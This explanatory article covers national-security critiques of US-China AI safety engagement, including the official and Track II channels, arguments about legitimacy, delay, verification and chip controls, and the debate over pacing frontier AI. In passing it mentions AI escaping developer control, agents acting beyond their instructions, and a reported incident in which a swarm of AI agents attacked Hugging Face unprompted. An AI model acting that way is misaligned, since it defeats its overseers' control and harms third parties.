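# National-security critiques of AI safety engagement with China

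## The talks, the participants and the accusation

AI safety engagement with China means talking with Chinese officials or experts about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, through government meetings, joint statements or technical exchanges. The American and Chinese governments began such talks in 2023, and private experts started somewhat earlier. They discuss dangers that cross borders, such as terrorists building a biological weapon with a model's help, or an AI system escaping its developers' control. Some Americans, including China hawks (people who see China as an adversary and favour pressure over accommodation), technology investors and some officials, believe these contacts do harm and accuse Western AI safety work of helping the Chinese government. Safety researchers and some former diplomats reply that talking to China does not mean trusting it, and that many of the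 accused want tougher limits on China's chip supply than their accusers do.

The accusation contains five claims, which rest on different facts, so that a person can accept one and reject the rest.

The critics' first objection is that engagement gives Beijing legitimacy. They say Chinese officials who sign a safety declaration look like careful managers of a dangerous technology, whether or not anything changes at home. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat now at the research organisation GovAI, lists the wish to look like a "responsible power" among the reasons a government may have to talk and do nothing. Kimmel says both governments may have such reasons, while the critics are concerned with Beijing's.

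Critics also say that engagement gives Beijing intelligence. American laboratories most need to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A rival can also partly reproduce a model without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Kimmel counts China's distillation of American models among the hawks' grievances. Neither method requires a safety dialogue, so the claim must concern what experts accidentally reveal or teach one another when they compare methods of testing models. Some Chinese experts, in turn, worry that joint evaluations could become a channel for collecting intelligence on Chinese AI firms, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an article by a participant in several unofficial exchanges. The former US officials interviewed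 for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) count what Washington learns about Beijing's advances and weak points as a reason to talk.

The claim about time concerns frontier AI, the most capable models at a given moment, where American companies lead by months. According to Geopolitechs, the US government's AI testing centre reportedly put DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model in the spring of 2026, about eight months behind the best American ones. With so small a lead, delay is valuable to the side that is behind, and Kimmel reports the hawks' view that drawn-out negotiations stall changes to a status quo that suits Beijing. Negotiations have this effect only if American officials put off something they would otherwise do, and in at least one recent case they did not. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 16 November 2026, three days before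 President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Critics also claim that engagement serves Beijing's campaign against US chip export controls, because Beijing uses safety meetings to call for lifting them. Training and running AI models takes computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips that American companies design. The controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, but they are not a complete ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD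 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

The remaining claim is that the domestic rules safety advocates want would slow only the United States, as would pacing, the proposal to slow frontier development deliberately so that safeguards can keep up. Sen. Warner's office (2026) published a letter in August in which senators warned the administration against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models while Chinese ones look cheaper and easier to get. The senators asked for a clear public framework, so they were objecting to bad rules rather than to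 all rules. Federal policy is light in any case. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, and which expressly disclaims any licensing regime. Supporters of engagement can also use the hawks' premise to argue for talks. Geopolitechs reasons that if reviews slow American releases, Washington has a strong motive to get China to adopt similar ones, which it cannot do without talking.

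### The channels

Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. Track I talks involve only governments, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, and Track II talks involve only private experts.

American and Chinese government officials held a single round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. A two-year freeze followed, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows and promotes AI safety work in China. Geopolitechs suggests that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws, helped to end the freeze. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, with Bessent leading the American side. The first session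 took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a further round for November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks a dialogue on "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI.

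Bessent has since said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) is from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, but it quotes him directly. The intelligence claim is about technical exchanges of this kind.

Unofficial meetings continued through the freeze. Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. An essay on China-US Focus notes that most participants in such dialogues on AI have been foreign-policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. A long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing has produced a shared glossary of AI terms. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026)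 cites the glossary as evidence that research ties grew while official ones broke down. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held its own meetings on loss of control over AI in Shanghai and Beijing before the May 2026 summit. In *Ahead of Beijing*, the institute's account of the trip, Kelly insists that common cause on that risk "is not a concession".

The two delegations often want to discuss different subjects. In the Track II exchanges that the Geopolitechs writer attended, the Chinese side wanted to discuss American chip restrictions, rules on content and copyright, and other matters regulators were already considering, while the Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and AI agents that act beyond their instructions. Ryan Hass of Brookings, introducing a discussion in Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue*, said he had met scepticism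 about Track II both in government and since leaving it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, and they deal more directly with extreme risks than any other unofficial channel. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) lists among the signatories of the 2024 IDAIS statement Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed research institute. The 2023 IDAIS statement recommended "red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them.

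The AI safety summits bring together governments, AI companies and researchers. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States, China and 27 other governments signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Western governments founded. Those institutes have their own network, and the American hosts of its San Francisco meeting in late 2024 left China out.

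China co-sponsored an American-led UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in 2024 (Siddiqui, 2025). In July 2026 all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and heard the preliminary report of a 40-member scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The United States sent a White House adviser and kept its participation at working level.

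China also runs its own forums. The main one is the World AI Conference, a yearly gathering of officials, companies and academics in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization there in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement at the 2026 conference.

### The camps

Semafor observed after the May 2026 summit that the argument over talks "doesn't cut cleanly along partisan lines". It does not divide hawks neatly from safety researchers either, because a person's view on talks with Beijing is a poor guide to their views on chips or domestic rules.

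Some prominent hawks favour talks, including Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, but still recommends a narrow dialogue if Washington combines it with maximum pressure on export controls. After the September summit, he said that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Analysts at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accept talks but oppose signing agreements. Their *AI Dialogue with China* criticises Beijing for sending diplomats instead of engineers to the talks with the Biden administration, and Washington for now putting the Treasury in charge of a technical subject.

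The *AI Next Steps Letter* (14 May 2026) expresses doubt that China would keep an agreement and proposes a test for when to talk anyway. If a policy would serve American security even with China cheating, Washington loses nothing by asking China to reciprocate. The test avoids the need to trust China, but it excludes every measure that makes sense only if both countries adopt it. Many people consider pacing such a measure, and the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked negotiators to put it on the September agenda.

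Safety advocates often want stricter chip controls. The *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, asked senators to stop foreign adversaries from renting through the cloud the advanced chips that they may not buy, a request that hawks could also support. The financial journalist Sebastian Mallaby does favor looser controls, as hawks expect of people who support safety talks. He wants a safety agreement with China partly because he thinks the chip controls have failed, an argument he defended in an interview with The Wire China.

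Another camp opposes both safety rules and chip controls. Many of its members are accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, and technology investors are prominent among them. On chips, their natural ally is Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom the Straits Times calls one of America's biggest supporters of selling high-end chips to Beijing. The administration has sometimes sided with this camp and sometimes not. It allowed H200 sales to China in December 2025, which hawks in both parties protested, and restricted chips again in November 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that Trump promised in Shenzhen that month to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In the same city, he agreed with Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI.

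Supporters of engagement disagree about how much it can achieve. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people from Track II and AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software, while the Track II group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. The sample is very small, thirteen people from one diplomat's circle and its referrals, though one would expect people who have sat through failed talks to be less hopeful.

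### Timeline

- **November 2023:** Bletchley Declaration; the United States and China both sign.
- **March 2024:** IDAIS meeting in Beijing; UN General Assembly resolution on AI.
- **May 2024:** US-China government talks on AI, Geneva.
- **November 2024:** Biden and Xi statement on human control over nuclear weapons.
- **February 2025:** AI Action Summit, Paris.
- **July 2025:** Li Qiang proposes the World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai.
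- **December 2025:** Trump administration allows H200 sales to China.
- **13–15 May 2026:** Trump and Xi summit, Beijing; agreement to start an AI dialogue.
- **6–7 July 2026:** UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva.
- **17–20 July 2026:** World AI Conference, Shanghai.
- **September 2026:** opening session of the new dialogue, within the trade consultations.
- **23–25 September 2026:** Xi's state visit to the United States; agreement on an incident channel.
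- **16 November 2026:** new US chip restrictions.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
- **3 December 2026:** White House officials meet the companies that signed the administration's AI accord.
- **Mid-December 2026 (planned):** Trump and Xi at the G20 summit, Miami.

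## The security case against safety talks with Beijing

Hawks who oppose safety talks think Chinese officials attend them to look responsible, to stall and to learn. They also argue that Beijing means something different by "safety" and "controllable", and that it breaks promises nobody can check. In their view, American officials speak frankly and keep their word, so talks hurt the side that takes them seriously.

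Hardly anyone states all of this at once. McGuire, who has worked on both AI and arms control, comes closest. He was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia before he joined President Biden's National Security Council. McGuire says the Chinese government treats safety dialogues as a way to get technology it needs to close the gap. He cites the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where he says American experts described shared dangers and the Chinese complained about chip controls. The complaint shows what Beijing wanted most, but not that it learned anything. Nor does it show that Beijing was indifferent to the dangers, since governments often use whatever meeting they can get to press their main grievance.

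Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought a channel on AI would probably involve intellectual property theft. He did not explain how talks between officials would lead to theft. He said he did not see the path now, but he did not rule talks out for good. Two colleagues disagreed. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former State Department officer, was open to a dialogue but wanted details. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, hoped one would lead to "some kind of international agreement".

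Other hawks have objected more narrowly to Chinese influence on American domestic policy. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, spoke to Fox News in April 2026 about a Capitol Hill panel to which Senator Bernie Sanders had invited two Chinese academics. Sobolik said that Americans should ask about child safety, community impact and lost jobs, but should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in doing so. His objection concerned domestic subjects and does not obviously extend to American and Chinese officials discussing terrorism. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, objected to the lack of reciprocity. Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus, whose founders had already moved to Singapore, and he thought it absurd to offer China a say in American policy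 while it shut American companies out.

Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania belongs with these critics, although he did not discuss talks in his July speech, *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership* (2026). He described an "existential race with Communist China" and noted that Chinese and Russian media warn Americans against data centres while Beijing cuts power costs for its own. He advised listeners to be suspicious when an adversary urges them to stop building what it is racing to build. He also asked for "extraordinary scrutiny" of models that pose credible biological, cyber or nuclear risks, the dangers that supporters of talks most want to raise with Beijing.

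### Looking responsible and playing for time

The legitimacy argument holds only if talks give Beijing a reputation it would otherwise lack and if Beijing gains something from that reputation at America's expense.

China already had standing from Bletchley, the UN and its own AI organisation before the new dialogue began. Another technical meeting adds little to that, but a dialogue announced by the two presidents adds more because it presents China as America's equal on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* contains some evidence that Beijing valued this. After the May summit, China announced the AI dialogue as a formal outcome, while Washington for some time issued no parallel statement. That difference fits the hawks' reading, but it also fits the simpler possibility that the White House was wary of its own hawks. It did not last, since Trump and Xi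 both endorsed the dialogue in September (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

It is harder to tell whether the reputation benefits Beijing. It might win foreign sympathy for Beijing's complaints about chip controls, or attract governments that want a careful supplier of AI models. It might also constrain Beijing, because a government that has advertised its caution has more to lose if others catch it being reckless. The legitimacy argument therefore depends heavily on whether others can check what China does, since the constraint works only if they can.

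Hawks do not always separate the two versions of the argument about delay. In one, Beijing uses talks to hold off binding international rules on AI, a motive that Kimmel also mentions. But most hawks do not want such rules, and the R Street Institute mainly fears that talks will lead to them. Someone who expects talks to produce nothing cannot also call a bad treaty a likely result. The two worries are consistent only if talks produce rules that the United States obeys and China ignores, and in that case the problem is mainly cheating rather than delay.

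In the other version, American officials hold back measures against China during the talks, and China uses the time. Whether the time helps China depends on chips. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026, and he thinks much tighter export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He does not show how he reached that forecast. If he is right, China would fall further behind during months of talks as long as controls were tight, but loose controls would let it buy, rent and smuggle the chips it lacks. He therefore wants Washington to tighten the controls during the talks and keep them off the agenda.

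In July 2026, while the administration was preparing for talks that would open two months later, Bessent said that Washington could impose sanctions on Chinese models if it found that their makers had stolen from American ones (Quartz, 2026). This was only a threat, but a government anxious to protect the talks might not have made it.

### What Beijing means by "safety"

The hawks have a strong argument about language. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security". Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) calls it "untranslatable", and discusses the many meanings of *kěkòng*, "controllable", and the long history of pairing the two words in Chinese technology policy. Xi used the pair at the World AI Conference in July 2026, when he called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel warns that such words can refer to protecting users,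 or to protecting China's technology industry and national security from foreigners. A joint statement in favour of "controllable AI" could therefore leave the Americans thinking they had agreed to prevent runaway systems, and the Chinese thinking they had won support for replacing foreign suppliers.

This is a good reason to distrust communiqués but a weaker reason to avoid talks, since negotiators can ask what the other side means and avoid ambiguous words. A promise to test whether a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, for example, means much the same in English and Chinese. Sacks and Triolo also say that China's safety specialists have moved from worrying about bias and deepfakes towards weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, which brings them closer to their American counterparts.

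The deeper disagreement is about who causes the danger. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Many hawks believe China's progress is the problem, and a shared dictionary would not settle that dispute. Schaefer also thinks Beijing might share nothing after a major AI accident in China, as she says it did with COVID-19. If she is right, the new incident channel would be least useful after such an accident, when Washington would most need information.

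Chinese officials describe their aims differently. Before the May summit, Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, proposed a "race to the top" on safety and said that drivers should check their brakes before setting off, according to AI Safety in China. His remarks are weak evidence of Beijing's intentions, because an insincere government would say the same.

### Promises that nobody can check

In a May 2026 letter, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed judging each policy by whether it would serve America even if China cheated (Sen. Jim Banks's office, 2026). He says calls for arms-control-style deals ignore the Chinese Communist Party's "long history of deception and non-compliance". He adds that AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, and that America's adversaries have often broken even nuclear agreements. Despite this distrust, Banks sees limited areas where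 talks make sense.

McGuire supports the same premise with the writings of Chinese strategists. He says leading military thinkers in the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington helped bring down the Soviet Union. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which he thinks taught American and Soviet leaders to take arms-control talks seriously. He says China has a poor record on its arms-control commitments, but gives no examples. Kimmel, who favours talks, gives an example from another field. In 2015 the American and Chinese governments promised not to support commercial hacking, but the promise proved unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge its intentions.

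McGuire concludes that nobody could verify an AI agreement today and that China would probably not keep one. He thinks a far larger American lead would change this, because Beijing would fear American AI enough to accept limits on both sides and would fear that superior American models would catch it cheating. But his own evidence suggests the opposite. If Chinese strategists see arms control as a way for the leader to keep its lead, they should be more suspicious of an offer the further behind they are. Kimmel makes this point about nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from behind, and he thinks this is the better guide to how China will behave on AI.

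Another former US official, Mark Beall, thinks the United States already has enough leverage. Writing in Townhall (2026) during the Beijing summit, he said the Geneva talks had produced nothing because Washington had no leverage then. He wanted one sentence in a joint statement acknowledging shared AI risk, and one official on each side with the power to set up coordination that would not affect the competition itself. He thinks a threat to both countries is a sound enough basis for dealing with each other, even without trust. McGuire agrees that the two countries share some dangers but thinks Beijing cares more about catching up. He and Beall differ over how frightened Beijing is, which outsiders can judge only from its behaviour.

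Some supporters of talks accept much of this case. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), called former officials' scepticism "appropriate" but still thought the administration was right to put AI on the summit agenda, because Chinese models would soon match the hacking abilities of the best American ones.

### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute's May 2026 paper, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", makes a milder case, using two treaties to argue that talks should stop short of binding agreements.

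R Street thinks an AI treaty would risk failing in the same ways as two earlier arms treaties. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. They kept to the limits for about a decade and planned their fleets around them. Then Japan withdrew in 1934 and built as it pleased, leaving the others with navies organised around rules their rival no longer followed. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, without the knowledge of the countries that complied. R Street argues that a model's parameter count doesn't track its abilities, and that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it.

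Both examples concern binding limits, so they are not evidence against talks, and R Street does not claim they are. It connects them to the dialogue by warning that talks tend to drift into agreements and noting that both treaties began with talks. But every agreement that worked also began with talks, and a great many negotiations produced no agreement. Given how little progress the former negotiators in Kimmel's poll expected, talks with China seem unlikely to drift into a treaty.

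The naval example is also weak evidence about cheating. R Street says that both treaties failed because governments could not easily verify compliance and could defect with few consequences. But battleships are hard to hide, and Japan left openly. It gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty kept the limits in force for another two years. The case shows that a treaty can leave its members unprepared when one of them withdraws, but governments can guard against that by planning for the end of the limits.

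The biological example fits AI better, because the Soviet deception worked for years. However, the convention had no inspection regime, and a country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The case is therefore strong evidence against signing an AI treaty that can't be verified, but much weaker evidence against one with inspections. The United States had also renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty, because President Nixon judged that it did not need them. Washington therefore gave up little more by signing the treaty, and by Banks's test signing it was reasonable.

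R Street's argument depends on whether anyone could inspect AI development, and counting parameters is not the only way to try. Kimmel describes a proposal called Plan A, in which both countries would declare their computing power and pause training by 2029. He calls it "wide-eyed" because China may see it as a covert way to contain its rise and is reluctant to be so open. His objection is about China's willingness, whereas R Street makes the stronger claim that compliance would be nearly impossible to verify even if both sides tried.

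R Street's model for safe dialogue is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which it values for communication in a crisis and not for producing treaties. But McGuire notes that the two governments agreed on the hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty in the same year, 1963. The negotiators limited the ban to nuclear tests that each side could detect from a distance, those in the air, in space and under water, and left out underground tests because they were harder to detect.

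### Bessent's two positions

In spring 2026, before Senator Sanders's late-April panel with Chinese experts, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked the senator for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Later that spring, he championed another conversation with Chinese experts.

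Two weeks later, he told CNBC from the Beijing summit that the two governments were discussing guardrails to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026) quotes him as saying they were doing so "because the Chinese are substantially behind us". He doubted that the two would be discussing this if China were ahead. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then take them to the world.

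Sanders thought the criticism inconsistent. He told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). But Bessent could oppose the panel and support the government talks without contradicting himself, because in both statements he wants America to write the rules. Chinese academics who address a senator's audience may influence American policy, whereas in talks between governments, as Bessent sees it, America is the stronger side and influences China.

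The principle is hard to apply. At the panel, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University proposed that American and Chinese scientists work together on safety standards and technical protocols, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. His proposal resembles the exchange of testing practices that Bessent himself later said he expected, in which some of the practices would come from China.

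His reason for talking also depends on a lead he fears losing. In June he said that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on Banks's website. If Beijing negotiates only because it is behind, Washington weakens its position whenever it helps Beijing catch up. On the day of Bessent's CNBC interview, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Bessent said he did not know about the approvals and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department.

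## The case that safety rules and slowdowns help China

Bessent's fear of losing the American lead also underlies the argument against safety rules at home, which accelerationists make most often. They believe that the country with the best AI will have the strongest army and economy. American rules slow companies subject to American law, while laboratories in Beijing and Hangzhou carry on. The lead is only a matter of months, so even a modest delay could lose it. On this view, a rule that slows an American developer helps its Chinese competitors, whatever good the rule does.

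The argument depends on the lead being both fragile and decisive. If a few months' delay can erase the lead, one may ask why holding it for those months matters so much. The best answer is that AI has begun to help build its own successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. If each generation of models speeds up the next, whoever is ahead when this process takes off could rapidly widen their lead, and a short delay beforehand could leave a country permanently behind.

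In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson accept that AI self-improvement is the strongest argument for a lasting lead. But they expect diminishing returns, so that a competitor would catch up soon after its own systems reached the same stage. Nobody can test that forecast yet, but they have better evidence about the recent past. OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson think rivals learned where to put their effort by seeing o1 succeed. If they are right, faster American progress also speeds up China's, and slowing down would shrink the American lead less than accelerationists assume, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also concludes.

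### From Andreessen's essay to federal policy

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known early version of this argument in a June 2023 essay. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes its central sentence, which begins, "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Andreessen wrote that Beijing sees AI as a way to control its population and would spread that system abroad through 5G networks, development loans and apps such as TikTok. He wanted American companies to build AI as fast as they could, and governments to help manage the risks without obstructing them.

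Andreessen also thought the danger of runaway AI was imaginary, because a machine has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone, so he saw almost no downside to speed. A reader who thinks the danger is real has to weigh it against the danger from China, and the essay contains little guidance on how to do that. The China argument was still useful in Washington. Andreessen said a month later that his conversations there about AI policy "go very differently" once China comes up, according to Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*.

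OpenAI (2025) applied the argument to US state laws in March 2025, when it sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. It counted 781 state AI bills that year and said China benefited from "regulatory arbitrage", because state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. It asked the federal government to override state rules on frontier model security for companies that joined a voluntary federal scheme, which it said would neutralise the potential benefit to China.

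OpenAI's claim is more careful than the usual one. A state law can cover any company that does business in the state, so DeepSeek is not exempt, but a state official would have trouble collecting a fine from it. Enforcement is even harder for Chinese models that anyone can download. The count of bills is weaker evidence, since most bills never become law. OpenAI's example of a state law on frontier model security was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed six months earlier.

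The same reasoning supports removing any burden that American companies face but Chinese ones don't. OpenAI also used it to defend training on copyrighted work, arguing that Chinese developers probably had the same data already and would ignore the owners' rights. Fortune (2025) noted the proposals' "frequent invocations of China".

Arbel and Tokson report that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Industry lobbyists made a similar argument for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 that July. The same month, the White House published its AI plan, titled "Winning the Race", with global dominance as the main goal. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, helped write the administration's policy.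 He said that if America lost the AI race to China, it should not expect to remain the world's leading country.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated the trade-off more openly than most when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI. He said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks that a system will not do what people intend. He said the department must accept this, but the quoted passage does not explain how he weighed the two risks.

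Some prominent Democrats share the premise that the stakes of AI competition with China are high. Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind China on AI would be behind in everything, from its economy to its schools. But someone who believes this can still support a safety rule that slows AI development only slightly, and high stakes are not evidence of how much a rule would slow it.

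### Moratoriums and auditors

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill for a moratorium on new data centres. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, objected that it would help China, so the argument is not limited to Republicans and technology investors. Warner does not oppose AI rules in general, as his August letter to the administration showed.

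His objection to the bill is also stronger than the same objection would be to a rule requiring developers to publish test results. America's advantage is greatest in computing power. If McGuire is right about how little computing power China will produce in 2026, a halt to building data centres would reduce the advantage that matters most. Warner also has a local reason to object, since Virginia has more data centres than any other state.

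By September, the argument had moved from data centres to AI development itself. Asked about regulation on CNN that month, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, warned that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he told reporters that a moratorium on development would make America lose its edge and that companies could regulate themselves (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

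Johnson then called for independent auditors and transparency. He also expected Trump and Xi to make commitments to each other about AI, though he rejected an international regulator. Audits take time and money, but he did not suggest that they would let China win the race. His position is therefore narrower than his warning, since he opposes a halt and government orders to slow down but accepts some checks that would slow a company a little. He left open whether a law should require those checks.

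### The reaction to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Johnson was speaking days after Amodei had called on developers to slow down. Under Amodei's plan, companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to employees', which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where laws were an obstacle. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments to the extent they could verify it. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training and could be done without America losing its lead.

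Amodei had made the race argument himself in January, when he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that developers could not slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). He says he changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building new AI and a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that he still thinks China limits how far democracies can slow down. The size of their lead determines how much time they can spend on safety.

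Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Elliot Leavy (2026) made a fuller case against it in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He wrote that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model, free to download and modify, on which everyone else builds. He thought Amodei's plan endangered both routes because it requires someone to test a model before release and withdraw it if something goes wrong, and nobody can withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. He argued that China already leads in open models, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months.

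Leavy is right that open models are hard to fit into such a plan. But the Chinese lead he describes arose before anyone adopted the plan, so American pacing cannot have caused it. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, instead blames the Biden administration. In a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), he says its policy locked American innovation "behind walls" and left the field to Beijing's models. Yet Biden's main AI order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, required companies to report on safety and did not ban them from releasing open models. Open American models can also help Chinese developers. According to Arbel and Tokson, DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, Meta's open model.

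In ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, since they were the frontier and could do so without a law. He suspected them of wanting regulation to protect their position, and thought they had a commercial reason to trade some power for reliability after the Hugging Face attack. On CBS a day later, he warned that the Chinese "will race ahead" if American companies paused all development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

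The two statements are consistent if Sacks thinks a modest slowdown is safe and a full pause is not. In that case, he and Amodei disagree more about law than about China. A month's delay shortens the lead by the same amount whether a company chooses it or Congress imposes it, so Sacks cannot tell the two leading companies to go ahead with a slowdown and also say that every delay helps China. He can still argue that companies would judge the right delay better than Congress, but that argument is about regulation and does not depend on China.

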